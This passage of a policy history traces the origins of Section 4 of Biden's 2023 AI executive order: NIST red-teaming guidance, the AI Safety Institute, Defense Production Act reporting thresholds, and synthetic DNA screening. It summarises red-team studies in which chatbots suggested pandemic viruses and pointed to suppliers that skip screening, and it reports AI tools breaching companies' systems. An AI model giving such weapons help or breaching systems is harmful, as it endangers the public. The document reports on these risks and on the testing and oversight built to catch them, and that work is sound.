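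NIST's work on AI testbeds began before the order. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 allowed NIST to set up testbeds to study how AI systems fail and how people attack them. That year NIST also released the first version of Dioptra, software that measures how much an attack degrades a model's performance.

| Provision | Before November 2022 | What the order added | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
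| Red-teaming guidelines, 4.1(a)(ii) | Permission to study attacks on AI | Tests of dangerous abilities | Probably new |
| NIST testbeds, 4.1(a)(ii)(B) | CHIPS and Science Act, Dioptra | Deadline, work with Energy and the National Science Foundation | Continued |
| Energy's tools, 4.1(b) | Weapons expertise, secure computers | Evaluation of AI models for weapons risks | Extended |
| Reports of test results, 4.2(a)(i)(C) | None | Binding duty on developers | New |

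The red-teaming guidelines were probably new. The AI RMF, NIST's main statement on AI risk, did not include red-teaming when it was published nine months before the order, and companies had promised in July to help develop this kind of testing. A weaker case can be made that the guidelines extended earlier work, because NIST already had a general duty to advance AI guidelines and some experience with attacks on models.

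### What NIST produced

In a June 2024 presentation, NIST (2024) put the AI RMF, the generative AI working group and the order on a single timeline of achievements. Presenting them as one steady programme is fair for the generative AI profile, although an agency has reason to describe its history that way. NIST had much less earlier work on red-teaming to build on. It began by asking the public for advice, and the response from IAPS (2024), an AI policy think tank, quotes questions on the profile, benchmarks for harmful capabilities and red-teaming.

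NIST published the Generative AI Profile on 26 July 2024, the order's deadline. An excerpt in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance* credits the working group set up in June 2023, which had concentrated on governance, the origin of content, testing before deployment and the disclosure of incidents. The profile lists twelve risks and suggests more than 200 voluntary actions. One risk is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Most of the others, such as confidently stated false answers, loss of privacy, bias and copyright infringement, affect people who use ordinary products, which fits the view that concern about products prompted this task.

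The guidance on dangerous capabilities came out the same day, but only as a draft. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* advised developers to work out in advance how someone could misuse a planned model, protect it from theft, measure the risk with methods including red-teaming, and release the model only once the risk was under control. This advice to test before release was voluntary and came nine months after the order, which some people thought had itself required such testing. A second draft in January 2025 added detail on cyber, chemical and biological risks.

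Trump revoked the order a few days later, before NIST had issued a final version of the guidance written for the reporting duty. Biden had intended companies to report tests based on NIST's guidance. Until it was ready, they were to report whatever tests they had chosen to run, and this stopgap was arguably the only version of the duty that ever applied.

### The AI Safety Institute and its successor

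The US AI Safety Institute, which the order does not name, produced the misuse guidance. Vice President Harris announced the institute on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, while she was in London for a British summit on AI safety. The Commerce Department placed it inside NIST, where it took on much of the work that Section 4.1 had assigned. The institute was new in 2023, since no earlier federal body had the job of testing frontier models, but it relied on NIST's existing legal powers.

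In August 2024 the institute signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to new models before and after release, which the order had not required. That autumn it tested models from both companies before release, jointly with its British counterpart. In November it formed a task force with the Departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services to study AI risks to national security.

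Revoking the order did not abolish the institute, because the order had not created it. NIST's list of its AI mandates marks the order as rescinded but still includes the 2020 Act. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "Safety" from the name. He made it industry's main point of contact in the government for voluntary testing and told it to assess foreign AI systems and concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The main subjects of its tests were still ones that Biden had listed in Section 4 of the order.

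The AI RMF also remains in place. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, and a notice on NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) states that a revision is in progress.

NIST expanded its testing in July 2026 by introducing the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that grades models in selected areas using exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Tests are fairer when developers have not seen the data, because they cannot train a model on the answers.

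In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, and officials settled the details of its cybersecurity tests at the start of August. Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems, according to Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. The 2023 order's example of a model that could find and exploit software flaws by itself had looked speculative to many people at the time, but by the summer of 2026 the companies were reporting this problem themselves.

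The White House official who spoke to Rozen did not explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) later found that the administration had not published the framework. In late 2026, companies can therefore bring their models to the centre voluntarily, but outsiders cannot check how its work fits with the White House's own tests. Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that frontier AI is exposing the limits of current testing systems. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for verifiable evidence in place of "institutional faith", which is hard to provide while the government does not publish its test methods.

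## Reporting duties for large AI models under the Defense Production Act

Section 4.2 used the Defense Production Act (DPA) to require developers of very large models and owners of very large computing clusters to report to the government, whereas the testing advice that NIST wrote under Section 4.1 was voluntary. The reporting requirement had earlier roots, although it looks more like a product of 2023 than any other part of the order. Congress passed the DPA in 1950, and the Commerce Department had long used it to question companies. Some of the people who proposed the new duty had handled technology and national security in the White House before ChatGPT came out.

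### Who had to report, and what

Section 4.2(a), printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose two duties. The first fell on companies that were developing a potential dual-use foundation model or showed an intent to develop one. They had to keep the government informed about:

- any training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
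- who owned and held the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need in order to run a copy, and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done in response.

A company that intended to build a large model had to report it even before the model existed. Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google as companies that would have to report on their future large models.

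The second duty fell on anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a potential "large-scale computing cluster", including individuals and organisations that were not companies. They had to report where the cluster was and how much computing power it had. They did not have to say who was using it or for what. (Reports on foreign customers of cloud companies came under a different law and a different part of Section 4.2.)

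Section 4.2(b) required the Commerce Secretary to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, define which models and clusters were subject to reporting, and keep the definition up to date. Until the definition was issued, interim thresholds of 10^26 operations for a model and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster applied. The cluster threshold covered only clusters whose machines exchanged data at more than 100 gigabits per second.

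It is not quite clear whether a model had to be dangerous as well as large to fall under the reporting duty. The law firm Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) read the order as covering only models that posed a "serious risk" and also met the technical conditions, so it expected the duty not to apply to most AI systems. But Section 4.2(b) required compliance for "any model" above the threshold, which suggests that compute alone determined which models were covered for the time being. On that reading, the developer of a weather model above the threshold would have had to report it. The difference mattered little in 2023, when only general-purpose models came near the threshold.

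### How large the thresholds were

A cluster at the threshold would need eleven and a half days at full speed to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs do not reach full speed because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40% of the theoretical maximum, a plausible figure for a well-run project, the same job takes 29 days.

The number of chips in such a cluster depends on which chip speed one uses in the calculation. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, works faster when it stores each number in 8 binary digits (bits) rather than 16. Nvidia also advertises a higher speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros.

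| Way of counting | Top speed of one H100, operations per second | H100s needed for 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers, no sparsity | About 1 × 10^15 | About 100,000 |
| 8-bit numbers, no sparsity | About 2 × 10^15 | About 50,000 |
| 8-bit numbers, with sparsity | About 4 × 10^15 | About 25,000 |

A cluster of Nvidia's previous chip, the A100, would have needed about 320,000 chips to reach the threshold at 16 bits. The order did not specify how to count computing capacity, so two lawyers' estimates for the same cluster could have differed by a factor of four, leaving them to disagree about whether it exceeded the threshold.

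A company could also have had to report a model without having to report the cluster that trained it. Reaching the model threshold of 10^26 operations in 90 days at 40% efficiency takes about 32,000 H100s, roughly a third of a reportable cluster by the 16-bit count. That is about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost $140 million at a rental price of $2 an hour, so very few organisations could have come under the duty by accident.

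The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token shows roughly how far existing models were from the threshold. OpenAI never published the figures for GPT-4, so its entry below is an outside estimate.

| Model | Released | Parameters and training tokens | Operations | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion, 300 billion | 3 × 10^23 | 0.3% |
| Llama 2, largest version | July 2023 | 70 billion, 2 trillion | 8 × 10^23 | 0.8% |
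| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Unpublished | About 2 × 10^25 | About 20% |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | July 2024 | 405 billion, 15.6 trillion | 4 × 10^25 | 38% |

If the estimate for GPT-4 is right, the model would have needed five times as much compute to reach the threshold, so the Congressional Research Service overstated how close it was by describing it as just short. But the largest training runs had been growing severalfold each year, so officials could expect one to cross the threshold within a year or two.

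### How the proposal took shape in 2023

Staff of RAND, the think tank that Jason Matheny left the White House to run, discussed the idea publicly in three appearances before Senate committees.

On 8 March 2023, six days before the release of GPT-4, Matheny's testimony *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023) suggested treating AI hardware as critical infrastructure. Congress or the agencies could then "consider requirements for tracking" where the hardware went and what people used it for. The testimony did not mention the DPA, a threshold or the reporting of models, and it proposed only that officials "consider" a regulatory framework for AI.

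By 19 April the suggestion had become a much more definite proposal from Matheny to use the DPA, with three example thresholds. The stated aim was to keep advanced AI away from "bad actors". He proposed it together with export controls on chips and contract terms that would make AI developers guard against theft. GPT-4 had come out between the two hearings, which may explain the change, but the audience was also different. In April Matheny was speaking to an armed services subcommittee, whose members would have found a defence statute a natural tool.

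Matheny's threshold for training runs, 10^27 bit operations, is probably closer to the order's 10^26 operations than the tenfold difference suggests. He did not define "bit operations", but the term likely means the number of operations multiplied by the number of bits in each, because the government's October 2022 controls on chip exports to China had similarly measured chips by multiplying operations per second by bit length. On that reading, a run using 16-bit numbers reaches the threshold at 10^27 ÷ 16, or about 6 × 10^25 operations, and a run using 8-bit numbers reaches it at 1.25 × 10^26. The order's threshold falls between these two figures.

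Matheny's figure for clusters, 1,000 chips, was much lower than the order's. At 40% efficiency, 1,000 H100s would need about five years to perform 6 × 10^25 operations, so most of the clusters reported under such a rule could not have produced a reportable model in a reasonable time. The three numbers look like examples rather than a worked-out scheme.

The order's figure of 10^26 operations had appeared in testimony given on 19 September by Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) proposed security rules for models trained with more than that number of operations, which he called several times larger than any earlier AI system. Concern about frontier risk runs through the testimony, which warns that AI could speed the spread of biological, cyber and nuclear weapons and that the release of a dangerous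 model would be hard to reverse.

| Alstott's proposal | What the order did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips report them, secure them and check who runs very large computations | Owners report clusters, at a threshold about ten times higher; checks apply only to foreign cloud customers | Weakened |
| Developers above 10^26 operations protect their models from theft | Developers above 10^26 operations describe their protection | Weakened |
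| Independent assessors examine models before training, during it and before release, and unsafe models can be held back | Developers report the results of their own tests | Mostly left out |
| Companies and agencies get a safe harbour for sharing safety problems | Companies report to the government in confidence | Left out |
| DNA synthesis firms check their customers | Section 4.4 uses conditions on federal research money | Weakened |
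| Firms screen synthetic DNA for dangerous sequences | Section 4.4 uses conditions on federal research money | Weakened |

The third proposal was by far the most ambitious. Alstott compared it to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches, in which a company may not launch until officials are satisfied. Biden could hardly have set up such a licensing system by order, because no statute provided for licensing AI models. The DPA did let the president demand information, which probably explains why the order only made companies report on the things that Alstott's first three proposals would have required them to do.

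Parts of the order came from outside these hearings. The voluntary commitments of July already listed most of the dangerous abilities that companies had to report on. Anderljung and colleagues also suggested a threshold of 10^26 operations in July, two months before Alstott did.

### RAND's part in the drafting

Given these similarities, RAND staff may have written this part of the order. Politico reported in December 2023 that they had a large part in it, and Senator Ted Cruz summarized the report's main claims in a letter to Matheny dated 13 September 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to Cruz, Politico found that RAND's senior information scientist and other staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had worked on Section 4 in particular. Alstott had used the same job title before the Senate.

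RAND acknowledges that it helped with the order but disputes how much. Cruz wrote that, a few days before Biden signed the order, Matheny acknowledged RAND's help with the drafting, and that a spokesperson later described this help as initial recommendations for some provisions. In 2025 RAND told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order but that its researchers had provided technical expertise on request. These statements are compatible if Matheny's colleagues did the work. It remains unclear whether RAND only gave recommendations or also supplied drafts, and nobody has published the drafts.

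Cruz was hostile to the order, and parts of the letter are wrong or strained. The letter describes Section 4 as a plan to control speech, but speech was not among the four subjects on which companies had to report red-team results. Cruz also wrote that the order let officials monitor every company that even considered developing an AI model, which ignores the compute threshold. The claim that the order "captures all six" of Alstott's recommendations is fair about the subjects covered, except for the safe harbour, but it overstates the requirements, because Biden adopted none of the six at full strength.

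The records that the Washington Examiner obtained in 2026 about Matheny's hiring of Ben Buchanan concern an earlier period. Matheny used a law for borrowing outside experts, so Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed it each month. By hiring Buchanan, Matheny helped staff the office that later handled AI policy. Alstott had also worked at the White House, on the National Security Council and in the Office of Science and Technology Policy. RAND therefore had easy access to the drafters, but that doesn't show that RAND wrote the text.

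It is very likely that RAND staff contributed to Section 4 and fairly likely that they supplied some of its wording. The source of the 10^26 figure is still uncertain, because it was in circulation before Alstott used it. In tracing the origins of this reporting duty, when it was proposed matters more than who drafted the legal language, and every known proposal for it dates from March 2023 or later.

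### The case for older roots

The best argument that Section 4.2 continued earlier work is that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has long surveyed American industries under Section 705 of the DPA to find out whether they can supply what national defence requires. Companies must answer these surveys, which typically cover employment, supply chains, finances, production and research. President Barack Obama's Executive Order 13603 of 2012 delegated this power to the Commerce Department, and the department already had a part of its regulations devoted to such surveys before it considered asking about AI.

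In 2024, BIS proposed permanent rules for AI developers that would have fitted into that system by adding one section to the existing regulations on industrial surveys (Federal Register, 2024). BIS planned to collect the answers under an approval it already held for surveys in general, and did not expect the new reports to add enough work to change the official estimate of the burden.

An ordinary survey covers an industry at one moment. The new section, to be called "Special requirements for on-going reporting", would have required companies to report every quarter on products they had not finished. The reports would also have covered new subjects, such as whether a product could help somebody make a biological weapon. An ordinary survey of aircraft parts makers, for example, is about whether they can produce enough parts.

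The second argument is that researchers had already seen computing power as a way to oversee AI for several years. In 2018 OpenAI published estimates showing that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every few months, which made it an obvious thing to monitor. Compute is also practical to regulate, because large runs need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, and a developer can estimate how much compute it will use before training starts. The chip controls of October 2022 wrote this approach into law, though they applied to exports rather than to American developers.

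Policy researchers had also connected the DPA with AI. In 2021 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown centre that Matheny founded, published *A DPA for the 21st Century*. The study treats Title VII, which contains the power to demand information, as a set of tools to build and secure the country's "National Security Innovation Base". Matheny's April proposal thus followed earlier work on the Act at CSET, even if it was new to the Senate.

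Both reporting duties in Section 4.2 are new provisions, because none of the earlier work was a precursor in the sense used for the rest of the order. Think-tank reports do not oblige agencies to act, the export controls regulated other people, and the DPA permitted industry surveys without requiring one on AI. The duties could be called extensions if all surveys under Section 705 are treated as one programme, since the order gave that programme a new subject. Under either classification, they exist because of the 2023 surge in concern about AI risk. The earlier work explains why officials could put together a detailed scheme so quickly.

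### Was the Act meant for this?

Section 705 allows the president to obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the DPA. Under a later clause, this power includes studies of industry's capacity to support national defence. The dispute was over the condition that the information must serve the purposes of the Act, since few people doubted that the wording was otherwise broad.

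In *Executive Orders on AI*, written for the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, Mehra (2025) makes the fullest case against this use of the DPA. Mehra argues that the Act exists to make sure the country has enough of the goods that defence needs. Presidents have used it to give military contracts priority during the Korean War, speed up the Trans-Alaska Pipeline and get ventilators made during the pandemic. In each case something tangible was scarce. AI was not in short supply in 2023, and Mehra thinks the information was meant to prepare for future regulation.

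Mehra thought that Section 4.2 might fail in court on two grounds. First, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a federal appeals court held that a president who relies on a broadly worded statute must show a clear link, or "nexus", between the order and the statute's purpose. Second, under the Supreme Court's "major questions" doctrine, judges hesitate to find a power of great economic or political importance in vague wording.

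Others put the objection more broadly. Chilson had made a version of it to Congress in 2024. The National Taxpayers Union, in *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*, complained of a "slow but steady growth" in how broadly presidents interpreted the Act, and warned that companies would come to see the Act as a risk when deciding whether to invest in new technology.

The Commerce Department replied in its 2024 proposal that makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and security software already used AI and would need the most capable models to keep up with foreign competitors. The government therefore needed to know, the department said, how many companies were building such models and whether it should encourage more of them. It also needed to know whether the models were reliable enough for work in which an accident could kill someone, and whether an enemy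 could disable or manipulate them. The department added that the defence industry had to prepare for adversaries who used the same kind of model to develop weapons.

Several things favour the department. The DPA's definition of national defence includes homeland security, the protection of critical infrastructure and some emergency preparedness, so it covers more than military supply. The Act's statement of purpose, on GovInfo, refers to "appropriate steps to maintain and enhance the domestic industrial base". Mehra's history is mostly about the powers to direct contracts and pay for factories. A shortage matters less to a power to ask questions, since officials may need to ask to find out whether a shortage exists. Mehra also draws many of the order's supposed motives, such as discrimination and the labelling of AI-made content, from parts of the order other than Section 4.2, which refers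 to national defence and critical infrastructure.

The major questions argument looks weak on economic grounds. BIS estimated that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies. With 15 companies, the most BIS expected to cover, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one person's work. The estimate may be low, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor for the reports to cost as much as a single training run.

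Still, the department's reasoning fits poorly with the rest of the order. Section 4.2(a) says that the reports are meant to ensure "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", a concern with supply that fits the DPA. Section 3(k) describes the same models as possible aids to weapons-making that might evade human control. Biden's main reason for wanting the reports was surely the danger, but the lawyers had to explain them in terms of availability because that was the ground the statute offered. A court that looked only at the text would probably have upheld the duty to report clusters and training plans, which resembles an ordinary industry study, but the duty to report tests for self-replication was more open to legal challenge.

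Mehra accepts that a president could lawfully make AI companies disclose security weaknesses if the order focused on specific foreign threats and tied each demand to a defence need. The dispute is therefore about how Biden justified the reports and how much he asked for, rather than about whether the DPA can ever apply to AI models. No court ruled on the question while the order was in force.

### From a survey to a proposed rule

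The 90-day deadline was 28 January 2024. On 26 January, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning relevant models. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported the start of the scheme on 29 January. BIS has not published the answers, and the DPA generally forbids it to do so.

The permanent version took much longer. BIS published its proposed rule on 11 September 2024 and accepted comments for a month. Under the proposal, a company would have had to notify BIS each quarter of any relevant activity planned for the next six months. For example, a developer planning to start a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations in September would have had to include it in its 15 April notification. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them and a week to answer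 any follow-up questions. Once the company had nothing more to report, it would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop notifying BIS.

BIS kept both of the order's main thresholds but changed how they worked:

- Any training run above 10^26 operations triggered a notification, whether or not the model met the definition of a dual-use foundation model.
- One multiplication followed by one addition counted as two operations, and companies had to ignore sparsity when working out a cluster's speed. The proposal still did not settle whether to count in 8-bit or 16-bit operations.
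- The networking speed for a cluster rose from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, and the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre disappeared.
- "Training" included later stages such as fine-tuning a model on human feedback.

The proposal also added a fourth reporting topic to the order's three: "other information" about safety, reliability or risks to national security. The introduction to the rule incorrectly presented this topic as a requirement of Section 4.2 of the order. With such an open-ended category, BIS could have asked about almost anything, which would have strengthened Mehra's complaint.

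In September 2024, BIS believed that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the compute threshold was still higher than "all or virtually all models in use". That month Elon Musk's xAI announced it had switched on a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips in Memphis. Such a cluster is slightly below the threshold of 10^20 operations per second if 16-bit operations are counted, and at nearly twice the threshold if 8-bit operations are counted.

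The penalty for ignoring the duty would have been small for a developer spending more than $100 million on a training run. The maximum fine under the DPA for refusing to provide information is $10,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Companies that sell to the government or depend on its goodwill had other reasons to comply.

The reporting duty lapsed when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule. By outside estimates, the first model clearly above the order's reporting threshold of 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok 3, which came out four weeks later.

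### The Act and the threshold since 2025

Revoking the order did not change the DPA, and officials have continued to consider using it to control AI companies. Grantham-Philips (2026), in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*, describes how the Act came up in a February 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose chief executive had objected to unchecked government use of AI. That dispute was about the government's own access to AI models, whereas Biden had used the Act to learn about their dangers. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, criticizes administrations of both parties for turning the Act into a general tool of economic intervention.

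Congress has shown little sign of wanting to remove the government's power to demand information. Most of the Act lapsed briefly in late 2025, and the Congressional Research Service reported in August 2026 that the renewed powers were due to expire on 30 September. A House committee had voted 41 to 0 for a bill to extend them for five years. The bill would limit when a president can put government contracts ahead of others, but it would leave the information power largely unchanged and raise the maximum fine for refusing to $100,000.

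The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some tasks in Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary testing resemble those in Biden's order, and that the newer order creates a category of "covered frontier models". The thresholds in Section 4.2 of Biden's order were public. In October 2026, however, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not establish which models the unpublished framework covers.

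The 10^26 threshold has outlasted the order in state law. California's legislature used it in Senate Bill 1047, together with a minimum training cost of $100 million, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A year later Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, which applies to developers of foundation models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", the order's phrase. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, uses the same number.

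California required more than Biden had. Developers above the threshold must publish information about new models and report serious safety incidents to the state. The largest must also publish their methods for managing catastrophic risk, and they face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The legislature could create these duties directly, so it did not have to present dangerous models as a matter of military supply.

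In October 2023, the threshold of 10^26 operations was well above the training compute of every known model, but it now covers models that companies routinely sell to the public. Section 4.2(b) required the Commerce Secretary to update the technical conditions regularly, but in 2024 BIS proposed keeping the figure. The California law requires the state's Department of Technology to consider each year, starting by January 2027, whether the definition still fits.

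## Biosecurity and the screening of synthetic DNA

Section 4.4 of the order covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, "with a particular focus on biological weapons". Section 4.4(a) required studies of whether AI could help someone make such weapons, a question that became prominent in Washington only in 2023. Section 4.4(b) concerned companies that make custom DNA, which the government had been advising since 2010 to check their orders.

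### What screening checks

A biologist who wants a particular gene no longer needs a sample of the organism it comes from, and can instead send the sequence to a company that builds the molecule and ships it. According to EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025), short pieces can arrive within 24 hours in many parts of the world, and gene-length pieces take about a week. Almost all orders are for ordinary research, but someone could also try to order parts of a dangerous virus.

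To screen an order, the company compares the requested sequence with sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins, and it verifies who is buying. If it finds a match, it asks for more evidence, such as the customer's institution, the purpose of the work or the name of a biosafety officer. It does not automatically refuse the order, since vaccine researchers have good reasons to buy such material. If doubts remain, the company should turn the order down and contact the FBI.

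An industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, began screening in 2009, and HHS, the federal health department, published draft guidance that November. The final version, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010), was voluntary. It applied only to double-stranded DNA, and only to sequences unique to organisms and toxins that the government already regulated. Several commenters on the draft wanted a broader definition of a sequence of concern. HHS replied that scientists did not yet know enough about what makes an organism dangerous to write clear criteria, and it promised to review the guidance regularly.

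### A revision that began in 2020

In August 2020, about a decade after issuing the guidance, HHS asked the public whether to change it, citing "rapid and continued advances" in DNA synthesis and synthetic biology (Federal Register, 2020). HHS published a new draft in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out. It issued the final text on 13 October 2023, exactly thirteen years after the original and 17 days before Biden signed the AI order.

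HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) widened the advice considerably:

- It covers RNA and single-stranded DNA as well as the double-stranded kind.
- It asks suppliers to flag sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, as soon as that is practical, even if they come from an unregulated organism.
- It sets a minimum length of 200 units for the sequences that suppliers should screen, and recommends cutting this to 50 within three years.
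- It asks the makers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that let a laboratory produce its own DNA, to vet their customers and build screening into the equipment.

HHS attributed these changes to better synthesis methods and the spread of benchtop machines. It did not mention AI, although the year's debate about AI and biological weapons was at its height. This is good evidence that the revision had causes separate from that debate. The guidance was still voluntary.

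The White House had meanwhile addressed the subject in two documents of autumn 2022. The first, the *Executive Order on Advancing Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing Innovation* (2022), came out on 12 September. It treats AI as a useful tool for biologists and does not mention DNA synthesis. But Section 9 told agencies that fund life sciences research to use federal investments to "incentivize and enhance biosafety and biosecurity practices". That is the general idea behind the funding condition that Biden imposed a year later.

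The second document, the U.S. Government's *National Biodefense Strategy*, was more specific. It was published that October in response to the Covid-19 pandemic, with a plan that assigned tasks to agencies. One task was to improve the screening of synthesis orders and the systems for reporting suspicious ones, in consultation with industry. HHS and OSTP, the White House science office, were among the agencies responsible. The task had no deadline, and the plan did not explain how the government would get suppliers to cooperate.

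### From advice to a condition of funding

Section 4.4(b) of the AI order gave OSTP 180 days to establish a framework for screening purchases of synthetic DNA and RNA, and gave NIST the same time to start working with industry on technical specifications. The Department of Homeland Security then had 180 days from the framework's release to develop a way to stress-test suppliers' screening, and had to report the results every year. Within the same period, agencies that funded life sciences research had to require grant recipients to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that followed the framework.

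| Test | Screening of DNA orders, 4.4(b) | Studies of AI misuse, 4.4(a) |
|---|---|---|
| Cites a precursor | Yes, existing government guidance | No |
| Statute required it | No | No |
| Agency already at work | Yes, HHS since 2010 | No public programme before 2023 |
| New object | No, though AI is given as a reason | Yes, AI's help with weapons |
| Matches a 2023 proposal | Yes, RAND's | Yes, calls for government testing |
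| **Category** | Extended | New |
| **Motive** | Older biosecurity policy and frontier risk | Frontier risk |

The order told OSTP to incorporate "existing United States Government guidance" as appropriate, without naming any, and OSTP relied heavily on what HHS had written. Laboratories and suppliers with technical questions about the 2024 framework still have to consult the HHS guidance of October 2023, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

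It is harder to tell where the screening requirement came from. One possible source is the biotechnology order, which had already told agencies to use their funding to improve security. The other is concern about AI. Section 4.4(b) opens by saying that AI could "substantially" increase the risk of someone misusing synthetic DNA. Six weeks before the signing, Alstott of RAND had asked the Senate for compulsory screening of fragments longer than 50 units, as part of a package of AI rules. Three weeks after that request, HHS adopted the same length as its goal.

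Concern about AI is the more likely source of the funding condition. Agencies had been under a general instruction on funding for thirteen months, yet in October 2023 HHS still presented screening as something it "recommends", with no mention of grants. Seventeen days later the president made screening a condition of federal money. The content of the screening rule predated that year's concern about AI, which probably added the means of enforcement and the timetable. But Covid-19 had also given officials a strong reason to tighten biosecurity, and they might have turned to grant conditions a year or two later even without the concern about AI.

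Attaching the screening requirement to federal research grants did not fit the new worry very well. People who feared that AI would help terrorists were thinking of small groups or lone attackers, who do not usually have such grants. The condition could affect them only indirectly, because a supplier that had to set up screening to sell to American universities would probably then screen all its customers. A supplier that did not sell to universities would not have to change anything. Biden probably chose grants because no statute let the president order DNA companies to screen.

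### The warnings about chatbots and biology

Screening appeals to people worried about AI because it does not depend on controlling any particular model. Someone who gets information from a chatbot still has to obtain physical material. The Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* quotes a description of screening as "an effective, targeted measure" against the misuse of biotechnology that relies on AI.

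In June 2023, Soice, Rocha and colleagues linked chatbots to DNA screening in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* They described a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which three groups of non-scientists spent an hour asking chatbots for help in causing a pandemic. The chatbots suggested four viruses, explained in outline how scientists produce viruses from synthetic DNA, and pointed out that some suppliers do not screen their orders. Soice and colleagues recommended that outsiders test new models before release and that every DNA supplier screen its orders.

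Their evidence was thin. They called the class a "qualitative classroom exercise", with no detailed records, and every group used chatbots, so nobody could compare the results with what an hour of using a search engine would have produced. They also accepted that chatbots could not yet guide a novice through the whole process. The exercise involved no laboratory work, which is very different from collecting information.

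On 25 July 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a Senate subcommittee that the company had spent six months studying the subject with biosecurity experts. It had found that AI models could fill in some of the difficult steps towards a biological weapon, "but incompletely and unreliably" (Amodei, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, 2023). He expected that models might fill in all of them within two or three years if nobody added safeguards. TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023) reported that senators of both parties were alarmed.

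Amodei also told the senators that Anthropic had briefed government officials, "all of whom found our results disquieting". This is the most direct evidence of how the worry reached the people preparing the order. Outsiders could not check the findings because Anthropic made only a summary public. Amodei recommended protecting models and chips from theft, compulsory safety tests for new models, and more research on how to test them. These recommendations correspond to other parts of Section 4, but he did not ask for DNA screening.

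Casagrande (2023), in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, described the work of the biosecurity consultancy that Anthropic had hired to a Senate forum in December, five weeks after Biden signed the order. Staff with advanced degrees wrote several dozen questions covering every stage of a biological attack and asked each one at least ten times. The models often made mistakes or invented answers, but they got almost every question right at least some of the time. Versions that imitated the models of several months or a year earlier did significantly worse. Casagrande was more worried by this trend than by what the current models could do, and acknowledged that the exercise could not show whether a chatbot was any more useful to an attacker than a library.

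Section 4.4(a) was a reasonable response to evidence of this kind, because it mostly required more research. The Secretary of Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate, in consultation with AI companies and outside testers, whether AI could help people make these weapons, and to report to the president. The report had to include recommendations for "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of risky models, so Biden was at least considering much stronger rules than the reporting duties in Section 4.2. The Secretary of Defense had 120 days to commission a study from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine on how AI could raise or lower biological risks, and on the dangers of training models on government data about pathogens.

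### What controlled trials found

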